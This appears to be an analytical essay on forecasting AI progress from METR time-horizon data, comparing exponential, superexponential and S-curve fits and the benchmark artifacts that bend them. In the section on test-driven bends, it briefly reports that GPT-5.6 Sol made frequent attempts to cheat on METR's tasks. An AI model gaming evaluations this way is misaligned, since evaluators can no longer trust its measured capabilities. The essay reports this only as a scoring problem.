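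In this model, an infinite horizon requires ε to reach zero at a finite level of effective compute. If ε can only approach some minimum, the horizon has a ceiling, which is about 6,900 steps for a minimum of 0.01%. An AI that catches nearly all its own mistakes could have a very low ε, which is why Lifland emphasizes error correction so heavily. The model is too simple in at least one respect, because it implies that the 80% horizon should be 3.1 times shorter than the 50% horizon, while METR finds a factor of four to six. Tasks must therefore also differ in difficulty for reasons other than length.

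### People fail at long tasks too

People also succeed less often as tasks get longer, so an AI can reach human level without succeeding half the time at tasks of every length. In METR's original data, people succeeded in 286 of 558 attempts at the longer tasks. *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* uses METR's S-curve for people, which gives a 50% horizon of 98 minutes, shorter than GPT-5's 137 minutes in 2025. On that curve, people's success rate falls to 22% on 16-hour tasks and, if the curve continues, to about 3% on month-long ones.

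The post proposes a human-relative horizon, the longest task at which the AI is more reliable than the people METR tested. It is the point where the two S-curves cross:

ln t* = (β_A ln h_A − β_H ln h_H) / (β_A − β_H)

The subscripts A and H stand for the AI and the humans. GPT-5's success rate crosses the humans' at a task length of about 4.5 hours. GPT-5 does better on shorter tasks and worse on longer ones because its success rate falls more steeply with length. The human-relative horizon has doubled every 1.9 months, compared with every 6.8 months for METR's 50% horizon over the same period.

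The human-relative measure becomes infinite once the AI's success rate falls no faster with task length than a person's. METR's horizon becomes infinite only if longer tasks are no harder for the AI, a much stricter condition that people do not come close to meeting. Kokotajlo's argument therefore supports superexponential growth in the human-relative measure much better than in METR's, which is the one the AI Futures Model extrapolates.

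The same feature makes the measure unstable. GPT-5.1-Codex-Max had a human-relative horizon of 440 minutes. Claude Opus 4.5 had a slope of 0.40, against 0.38 for people, and a horizon of 444 billion minutes, or more than 800,000 years. The post warns against taking that figure literally. METR considers its human baselines weak, because the contractors had little incentive to finish long tasks and often failed for irrelevant reasons. If they could complete half of the 16-hour tasks instead of 22%, Claude's horizon would fall to 36 minutes, slightly below that of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max under the same assumption.

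The projected date at which AIs outperform people at every length changes much less. Fitting a hyperbola gives September 2026 with the measured baselines and April 2027 if people complete 80% of the 16-hour tasks. But this projection assumes that people's success rate keeps falling along the same S-curve for tasks hundreds of times longer than any they attempted.

### A forecast without time horizon

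Kwa responded to the sensitivity of d by leaving time horizon out of his simpler model for METR, because he suspects it is too poorly defined for anyone to determine d. The model instead uses f, the share of AI research that AI can automate, which follows an S-curve in log E. Kwa estimated that f was between 25% and 50% in January 2026, which would make human researchers 1.3 to 2 times as productive. His range for the steepness of the S-curve implies that going from 50% to 73% automation takes between 4.5 and 67 times as much effective compute. His ranges for f and the steepness are educated guesses, taken from other models and from asking around.

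Going from 37.5% automation, the middle of Kwa's range for f, to 99% takes between 3.3 and 9.3 OOMs of effective compute. The range for reaching a 125-year horizon is wider, from 4.9 to 21 OOMs for values of d from 0.9 to 1.1. Kwa's median date for 99% automation is in 2032, which requires no superexponential growth because the model assumes that software efficiency initially grows fivefold a year and that compute growth slows after 2029. Dates later than 2036 require both that automation respond slowly to effective compute and that returns to software research diminish steeply.

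The gain in precision depends on knowing f. One way to estimate f is to measure how much faster people work with AI than without it, but Filan, who worked at METR when he interviewed Lifland, said this had become hard because nobody wants to give up AI for an experiment. Kwa also assumed an S-curve because it is simple and because, under it, each further step in capability automates the same fraction of the remaining work. If the last tasks are unusually hard or easy to automate, his dates will be wrong in much the same way as those of a model with the wrong d.

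### Superexponential in task length, subexponential in taste

An AI's time horizon can follow a superexponential curve while its taste follows a subexponential one. In the illustration below, an AI starts with a 5-hour horizon and roughly the taste of a median researcher. The first doubling of its horizon takes 0.61 OOMs of effective compute, with d = 0.9, and its taste follows the December 2025 power law with a logistic ceiling of 37.

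| OOMs added | Time horizon | Factor over last OOM | Taste (T) | Factor over last OOM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 hours | – | 0.97 | – |
| 1 | 16 hours | 3.2 | 1.7 | 1.74 |
| 2 | 68 hours | 4.2 | 2.9 | 1.71 |
| 3 | 430 hours | 6.3 | 4.8 | 1.67 |
| 4 | 2.8 years | 13 | 7.8 | 1.61 |
| 5 | 200 years | 70 | 12 | 1.52 |

The curves bend in opposite directions because only time horizon becomes infinite at a human threshold. Kokotajlo defines it as the task length at which an AI falls behind people, so it is infinite for an AI that never falls behind, even one that is only slightly better than people. Taste measures how much each experiment is worth, and passing the best person has no special effect on it.

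Chess shows the same effect. Once no amount of thinking time would let a grandmaster beat the best program, the time needed became infinite, while the programs' ratings kept rising at a steady rate. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) compares such cases to coordinate singularities in physics, where a quantity becomes infinite because of the coordinates chosen. It argues that an infinite METR horizon would mean only that the AI could reliably do the kinds of task in the benchmark at any length.

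Reducing an already low error rate also lengthens the horizon a lot but adds little to the value of most work. In the model with independent steps, cutting the error rate per step from 0.1% to 0.05% doubles the horizon but raises the chance of success on a 100-step project only from about 90% to 95%. An AI's horizon could therefore grow by years with each OOM of effective compute while its usefulness on ordinary research tasks approached a limit.

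Of the two bends in the AI Futures Model, the one set by d helps determine when an Automated Coder arrives, and the taste ceiling matters mostly after AI has passed the best researchers. Kwa noticed that d also seemed to affect the later period, because raising it from 0.90 to 1.00 lengthened the time from Automated Coder to superintelligence from 2.7 years to more than four. One of the developers then delayed the Automated Coder by about the same amount by lengthening the current doubling time instead, and got almost the same result. Most of the effect probably came from the later start, because compute grows more slowly by then in the model.

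## Testing which curve the data support

METR's time-horizon measurements have supported both a forecast of steady exponential growth and a forecast of an approaching plateau. Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, make the case for the plateau. They took 15 models, each among the best of its time, from GPT-2 in 2019 to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November 2025, and fitted an S-curve to their horizons:

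h = γ / (1 + exp(−a(τ − τ₀)))

Here h is the 50% time horizon, τ is the release date, γ is the ceiling and a is the steepness. Growth accelerates until the turning point, τ₀, after which each month adds less than the one before. Ge and colleagues estimate that τ₀ was June 6, 2025. METR had fitted the same kind of curve to earlier data and found a turning point far in the future.

The S-curve fits the 15 models much more closely than METR's exponential does, with a mean squared error of 27 against 340. However, Ge and colleagues calculated the error on h itself, which gives almost all the weight to the newest models. Overestimating GPT-5's 137 minutes by 10% adds about 190 to the total squared error, while overestimating GPT-2's 2 seconds by a factor of 100 adds only 11. Their S-curve was fitted to minimise this error, whereas METR's exponential was fitted to minimise the error in ln h. The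 S-curve also has three parameters instead of two. Ge and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison is unfair and that they tested every curve on the data used to fit it. They consider both a plateau and continued exponential growth plausible.

METR supports the exponential by pointing out that a straight line explains 98% of the variation in ln h. That leaves more room for a bend than it seems to, because the horizons span a factor of several thousand. If ln h is spread evenly over that range, the typical model's horizon still differs from the line by about 40%. METR also objects to fitting an S-curve because its early part looks like an exponential, so without a visible slowdown, small changes in the data greatly change the estimated ceiling.

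### A product of S-curves

Ge and colleagues also propose a reason for a plateau. In their second model, a horizon is the product of two technologies, the base language model and the reasoning that developers have trained into models since late 2024. Each follows its own S-curve. They estimate that the turning point is November 21, 2024 for the base model and June 6, 2026 for reasoning.

They prove a theorem about a simplified version, which multiplies k S-curves of equal steepness with turning points spaced α apart. If x is time, the product behaves as follows:

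- Before the first turning point, every factor grows exponentially, and the product grows as exp(kx).
- Between the first and last turning points, the product is roughly exp(−(α/2)(k − x/α)²).
- After the last turning point, it stays between a quarter of its maximum and the maximum.

Taking the logarithm of the middle expression and differentiating gives a growth rate of k − x/α. Growth therefore slows gradually as successive technologies mature, and a short stretch of the curve can easily look exponential. Each new breakthrough adds another factor and postpones the plateau. In this account, anyone who extends METR's exponential assumes that breakthroughs will keep coming, and Ge and colleagues leave it to people who know the field to judge whether they will.

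If the curves for base models and reasoning were equally steep, the doubling time should have lengthened once base models matured in late 2024, but it shortened. METR's time horizons rose from 4 minutes for GPT-4 in March 2023 to 40 minutes for o1 in December 2024, doubling every 6 months. They then rose to 3 hours for GPT-5 in August 2025, with a doubling time of less than 4 months. The account can still explain this if reasoning improved much faster than base models had, which the fitted version of the model allows.

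### Forecasts against later models

Later models provide a fairer test. A logistic curve reaches half its ceiling at the turning point, and *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) lists METR's horizons from around that time as 92 minutes for o3, released in April 2025, and 110 minutes for Grok 4, released in July. The ceiling is therefore about 200 minutes. METR has since revised its task suite and now gives GPT-5 about 3 hours instead of 2 hours 17 minutes. Scaling the ceiling by the same factor raises it to about 4.4 hours.

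Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, has a horizon of 11 hours 59 minutes, 2.7 times that ceiling. Even the lower end of METR's confidence interval, 5 hours, is above it. Before the preprint's date of February 9, METR had already published horizons above the ceiling for Claude Opus 4.5 (about 5 hours, in December) and GPT-5.2 (about 6 hours, on February 4).

The table compares this forecast with two others. The exponential starts from GPT-5's 3 hours and doubles every 131 days. The superexponential comes from a graph published with *AI 2027*. A commenter on tdo's post read that graph as predicting an 80% horizon of 4 hours by the end of 2025.

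| Forecast | Tested on | Predicted | Measured | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| S-curve, 50% horizon | Claude Opus 4.6 | at most 4.4 hours | 12 hours | at least 2.7 times too low |
| Exponential, 50% horizon | Claude Opus 4.6 | 8 hours | 12 hours | 1.5 times too low |
| Superexponential, 80% horizon | Claude Opus 4.5 | 4 hours | 42 minutes | 5.7 times too high |

The exponential did best, but the margin depends on a single very uncertain measurement, METR's for Opus 4.6. Its interval runs from 5 to 66 hours, which is also consistent with a much steeper curve.

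METR's May 2026 measurement of Claude Mythos Preview cannot help show which curve the data support. The day METR added it, METR also warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. A month earlier, Donahue (2026), in *How Long Can Claude Mythos Work Alone?*, had predicted a horizon of 16 hours by fitting time horizons to models' scores on a combined capability scale. Publishing a forecast before the measurement is good practice, but this forecast was right at the limit of what METR's tasks can reliably measure.

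The two-technology model's forecast stays close to METR's exponential until about July 2026, so testing it requires later data. METR published new measurements in November, in Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues' *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026), adding tasks that would take people far longer than those in the original suite. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that some capabilities are still improving exponentially. Four months after the two forecasts diverged, then, no plateau had appeared in the tasks that METR can check automatically.

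The same update found AIs much weaker on tasks where success depends on judgement. METR staff considered none of the AI-designed evaluations useful, and AIs were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. These results show that AIs are less capable on such tasks, but determining the shape of the curve would require giving the same test to several generations of models.

### Four curves that fit equally well

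*METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* reanalyzes the data with more curve shapes. METR first estimates a horizon for each AI, then fits a line through the horizons, whereas the reanalysis fits everything at once using item response theory. It models a task's difficulty as increasing with the logarithm of the time people need, with a random term added because tasks that take people equally long can differ greatly in difficulty for an AI. Ability then follows one of four curves over time. A straight line means the horizon grows exponentially, and a quadratic means it grows superexponentially. A power law can bend either way, and a saturating curve has a ceiling.

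The four curves fit the data about equally well, though their forecasts differ by years. The analyst compared them by how well each one predicts results left out of the fit. The scores differ by at most about 6 points, which is too little to choose between them.

| Trend in ability | One-month horizon | 95% interval | 125-year horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | September 2028 | March 2028 – May 2029 | July 2032 | June 2031 – October 2033 |
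| Quadratic | November 2027 | March 2027 – October 2028 | December 2029 | July 2028 – March 2032 |
| Power law | January 2028 | May 2027 – January 2029 | June 2030 | December 2028 – January 2033 |
| Saturating | almost never | – | almost never | – |

The linear and quadratic trends reach one-month tasks 10 months apart and 125-year tasks 31 months apart. The saturating trend levels off before reaching either length. The choice of curve therefore matters more than any of the intervals, and because the data don't settle it, it depends on the forecaster's prior beliefs. The analyst also tried a curve that becomes infinite on a particular date. The estimate of that date hardly moved from the starting assumption, so the data contained almost no information about it.

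The fitted power-law curve bends upwards, and the analyst concludes that the data do not support subexponential growth, at least in that form. The saturating curve fits as well because it can be exponential for a long time and level off later, which a power law can't do.

METR staff replied that their data go back to 2019 and that the other shapes would probably fit the early models badly. When the analyst added those models, the scores became even closer, differing by about 3 points. The early data put a kink in the trend, which a single smooth curve fits poorly.

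Leaving out one result at a time is also a weak test of a forecast, because the fit still includes the same AI's results on other tasks and the results of AIs released just before and after it. The test shows how well a curve fits the existing data, but not how well it predicts the results of later AIs.

The intervals in the table are also too narrow because the reanalysis treats the time people need for each task as known. METR often has no measured time for the tasks that matter most. A statistician who works with METR recalled that only about 5 of the 30 longest tasks had times from people who finished them, and that the rest had estimated times.

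Estimates also differ because reliability can be defined in two ways. An 80% horizon can be the task length at which an AI has an 80% chance of succeeding on a task of average difficulty for that length, or on a task picked at random from those of that length. The second standard is much stricter, because hard tasks lower the average success rate more than easy ones raise it. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the reanalysis gives 21 minutes by the first definition and less than one minute by the second, compared with METR's 15 minutes. The METR statistician's Bayesian model gave recent AIs 80% horizons about twice as long as METR's. In the reanalysis, the choice of definition shifts the whole curve, moving forecast dates by 10 to 20 months, but has little effect on its shape.

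### How large a bend the data could show

A ceiling on time horizon would be hard to detect while AI is still far below it. If AI had reached 10% of the ceiling, a logistic cap would slow growth by 10%, lengthening a doubling time of 7 months to 7/0.9, or 7.8 months. That 11% increase is well within the uncertainty of the reanalysis, which estimates the recent doubling time at 4.3 months with a 95% interval of 3.7 to 5.1 (14% below the estimate to 19% above).

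Finding a bend also requires more data than measuring an average slope, because it means comparing two slopes, such as those of the earlier and later halves of the data. The uncertainty of a slope is proportional to 1/(S√n), where n is the number of models and S is the time they span. Each half has half the models over half the time, so its slope is 2.8 times as uncertain as the slope for the whole series, and the difference between the two slopes is 4 times as uncertain. The reanalysis implies an interval of 16% either way for the growth rate over the whole series, so the interval for the difference would be about 65% of that growth rate either way.

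Growth would therefore have to slow by about two-thirds between the first and second halves of the series before a forecaster could be 95% confident that it had slowed at all. The doubling time would have to lengthen from 7 months to about 20. If growth were logistic, AI capability would by then have averaged two-thirds of its ceiling over the second half.

The slowdown could also come soon after a long period of growth that looks perfectly exponential. Going from 10% to 50% of the ceiling takes as long as a ninefold rise in the uncapped curve, or 3.2 doublings. If each doubling takes 7 months, growth would fall to half its original rate only 22 months after a point when nobody could have detected the ceiling.

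### Bends that come from the test

Some bends in the curve come from the benchmark rather than from capability. To estimate an AI's horizon, METR needs both tasks that the AI usually completes and tasks that it usually fails. None of METR's roughly 230 tasks takes longer than 30 hours, and Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest. In *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance*, Timothy Lee (2026) quotes David Rein of METR on how noisy the estimate is, and concludes that nobody can tell whether the apparent acceleration of early 2026 was real or a statistical artifact. The essay *You’re gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR* calls for tasks that take people between 16 hours and 5 days.

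The shortage of hard tasks in METR's test has so far tended to steepen the capability trend, although one would expect it to flatten the trend. METR showed this in March 2026 by recalculating its results in several ways. Its formula assumes that an AI almost never fails very short tasks, so a few such failures make the fitted curve of success rate against task length shallower. Because the test has no tasks longer than 30 hours to constrain the other end, the shallower curve crosses 50% at a longer task length. When METR counted every task under 15 minutes as a success for Opus 4.6, the model's horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though the altered record was strictly better.

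Errors in task lengths have a similar effect. About 80% of individual human attempts come within a factor of 3 of a task's true length, and about 80% of researchers' estimates come within a factor of 4. METR is more likely to have overestimated the lengths of the tasks it records as longest, which inflates the horizons of the AIs that solve them.

Opus 4.6 also did unusually well on METR's few public tasks. It succeeded in every attempt at three AI research tasks that Opus 4.5 had completed in 0%, 25% and 50% of attempts. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on any of the public tasks, and METR suspects that Opus 4.6 is good at optimisation problems.

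The table shows how much these choices matter. Its last column gives the doubling time between GPT-5, at 3 hours in August 2025, and Opus 4.6, six months later. GPT-5 is at 3 hours in every row because METR found that the adjustments changed the estimates for older models much less.

| Calculation for Opus 4.6 | 50% horizon | Implied doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| METR's standard method | 12 hours | 3.0 months |
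| Success on every task under 15 minutes | 9 hours | 3.8 months |
| Adjusted for errors in task length | 7 hours 38 minutes | 4.5 months |
| Private tasks only | 7 hours 11 minutes | 4.8 months |
| Private tasks only, adjusted for errors | 5 hours 20 minutes | 7.2 months |

The first row suggests that growth has sped up sharply, and the last suggests that it has returned to its old rate of one doubling every 7 months. METR stresses that the adjustment for errors is very uncertain. All five figures lie within METR's confidence interval, and all exceed the ceiling of 4.4 hours.

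Until March 2026, METR's own calculation mistakenly included a penalty that made every curve slightly too shallow. Removing it cut the horizons of recent models by up to 20% and changed earlier ones less, so the mistake had also bent the trend upwards.

METR compared the formulas by leaving out one family of related tasks at a time and predicting the AIs' results on it. The version that predicted best assumes that every AI's success rate falls equally steeply with task length. It gives Opus 4.6 a time horizon of a little over 8 hours.

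*On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* confirms this on 228 tasks and 26 AIs, then improves the predictions further by dropping the assumption that difficulty rises in a straight line with the logarithm of human time. Estimated difficulty for AIs is nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes of human time. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. The best AIs crossed this flat stretch between early 2023 and late 2024. If the flat stretch is real, their ability rose little in that period and much faster afterwards, so the acceleration in ability is sharper than the acceleration in task length.

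A limit on tokens (the units of text that an AI reads and writes) can bend the curve downwards. METR's runs have token and time limits, and its staff check whether each AI had enough tokens. Without that check, an AI that needed more tokens for longer tasks would start to fail at the task length where it ran out. If the limit were enough for tasks that take humans 8 hours, any AI good enough to reach it would have a measured horizon of about 8 hours, and successive generations would appear to have reached a ceiling. Repeating the test with a higher limit would distinguish this effect from a real ceiling.

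*You're gonna need a bigger boat* argues that much of the improvement in AI coding during 2025 came from programs such as Claude Code, which manage a model's work. If a forecaster counts only model improvements in E but tests the model inside a better program each year, capability will seem to rise faster per OOM than it does.

Scoring is another source of error. METR found in June 2026 that its result for GPT-5.6 Sol depended heavily on how it scored the model's attempts to cheat, which were more frequent than those of any public model it had tested with the same setup. The last point on the graph would be higher if these attempts counted as successes than if they counted as failures.

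### Bends that come from the calendar

All of these curves use release dates, so they can also bend when the growth rate of E changes, even if each OOM of E is worth as much as before.

*METR Time Horizons* predicts a bend of this kind, with growth slowing in 2026 or 2027. It estimates that horizons were growing about tenfold a year by early 2026, compared with threefold before 2024. Reinforcement learning used to take up a tiny share of training compute, so developers could multiply it many times without using much more compute in total. Once it makes up a large share, it can grow only as fast as the total does, which would slow the growth of horizons.

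By autumn 2026, the evidence pointed towards acceleration instead. The most detailed account is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, which used internal data from Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, the scores of Anthropic's models had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. 80,000 Hours' *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* adds that a hiring spree, new data or a research breakthrough could have started the acceleration, but that METR did not think any of them could explain why it lasted.

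Even this result depends on which models are included. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* points out that the public models alone are consistent with a single jump at Claude Mythos and no change in the rate of progress. Including the unreleased models rules out that explanation and raises the estimated acceleration to 1.9, from the figure of about 1.7 that Anthropic had published with an earlier model.

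Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR, after accounting for its uncertainties, put the true acceleration between 1.3 and 3 times. METR cautioned that the index may overstate the improvement because it covers tasks that are easy to check. It also noted that progress between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make any later rate look fast. Anthropic also removed most of the evidence that METR found most useful. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) quotes Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish as saying that publishing the causes of the speed-up could give other developers a roadmap. Outsiders therefore cannot rerun the analysis with a different curve.

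If the acceleration is real, it could mean that E is growing faster or that each OOM now adds more to the score. Say E had been growing at 1.7 OOMs a year, 0.7 of them from training compute. If the score rises linearly with log E, 1.9 times the old pace requires 3.2 OOMs a year. Software would have to supply 2.5 of them, so software efficiency would be growing about 340-fold a year instead of tenfold. If software progress had only doubled, to 2 OOMs a year, E would be growing 1.6 times as fast as before, and each OOM would have to add about 20% more to the score than it used to. Both cases produce the same graph of score against date, but for any capability whose logarithm rises linearly with the score, the first is exponential in OOMs and the second is superexponential.

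METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) measures part of the acceleration without fitting a trend. METR gave researchers eight hours to make a training program run faster, and randomly assigned each to work with either Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5. Those with Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to reach the result that the others reached in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. As in the definition of effective compute, performance is held fixed and the gain is how much less input a better system needs. But the study covers only one task, an optimisation problem of the kind Claude models do especially well, and speeding up researchers does not speed up the whole company equally. Anthropic's employees had put their own speed-up at about 12 times in informal polls, but METR considered the polls very weak evidence.

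Evidence from the wider industry does not settle the shape of the curve either. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* compares how well several trends fit four measures of capability. On three of them, two straight lines fit best, and the line for reasoning models is two to three times as steep as the line for other models. Several smoothly accelerating curves fit nearly as well on any one measure, and the fourth measure shows no acceleration. Epoch AI adds that the arrival of reasoning models coincided with more reinforcement learning and more compute spent on each answer. A forecaster who leaves these out of E will see a bend in the curve at the point where reasoning models arrived.

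A pair of lines and a smooth bend are hard to distinguish because they can produce the same change in doubling time. If each doubling of task length takes 7% less time than the one before, the doubling time roughly halves after ten doublings. A single switch to a line twice as steep also halves it, but only the smooth curve keeps accelerating.

The Epoch Capabilities Index, which many forecasters use in place of time horizon, also has the yardstick problem. In *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, Jaeho Lee gives GPT-6 Astra 166 on the whole index, ahead of Claude Fable 5.1 at 164 and GPT-5.6 Sol at 162. GPT-6 Astra scores 170 on mathematics alone, but 164 on software engineering, behind Fable 5.1's 167. If the mix of benchmarks shifts towards mathematics over time, the trend in the combined score can bend even when neither subject's trend does.

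### A procedure for judging a fit

These problems suggest a way of testing whether capability is exponential in OOMs.

1. **Plot ln C against log10 E.** Capability (C) needs a scale with a true zero, such as hours or a taste multiplier. The estimate of E must not come from the same measure. If a forecaster calculates software efficiency by asking how much compute would have produced the observed time horizon, and assumes an exponential to do it, the graph of time horizon against E will be straight by construction. The cleanest data come from families of models that share a training recipe, where training compute alone supplies the horizontal axis. Across families, software efficiency should come from an independent measure, such as the error in predicting text. Token allowances, surrounding programs and scoring rules should stay the same for every model.

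2. **Test for curvature.** Fit ln C = a + kx + qx², where x is log10 E. A negative q means a subexponential curve and a positive q a superexponential one. The interval for q matters more than the best estimate. One that includes both positive and negative values is compatible with all three shapes, and a forecaster who reports only that the exponential "fits well" hides this. Repeating the fit without the newest model shows whether the bend depends on it, as it does when Opus 4.6 can be anywhere from 5 to 12 hours depending on the method.

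3. **Hold out the most recent models.** Fit each curve to the models released before a certain date, then predict the later ones from their effective compute. Removing models at random is a much easier test, since the remaining models surround the gap. Several cut-off dates are better than one, because a single cut-off just before a jump such as the arrival of reasoning models will favour whichever curve is steepest.

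4. **Compare the errors on the held-out models.** Errors should be in ln C, so that a forecast of half the true value counts the same for a short horizon as for a long one, and should take account of the uncertainty in each measurement. A prediction of 8 hours for Opus 4.6 is an acceptable result because METR's interval starts at 5. A curve with more parameters wins only if it predicts better. If several curves survive, the forecast should give a date for each of them, or weight them openly.

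5. **State the range over which the fit is used.** That means the lowest and highest E in the data, the matching values of C, and how far beyond them the forecast goes. From GPT-2's 2 seconds to the 16 hours at which METR stops trusting its measurements, time horizon has doubled about 15 times. Reaching the 125 years that Lifland thinks an Automated Coder needs would take another 14 doublings, so a forecaster who uses any of these curves to predict that date must extend it almost as far again as anyone has measured it.
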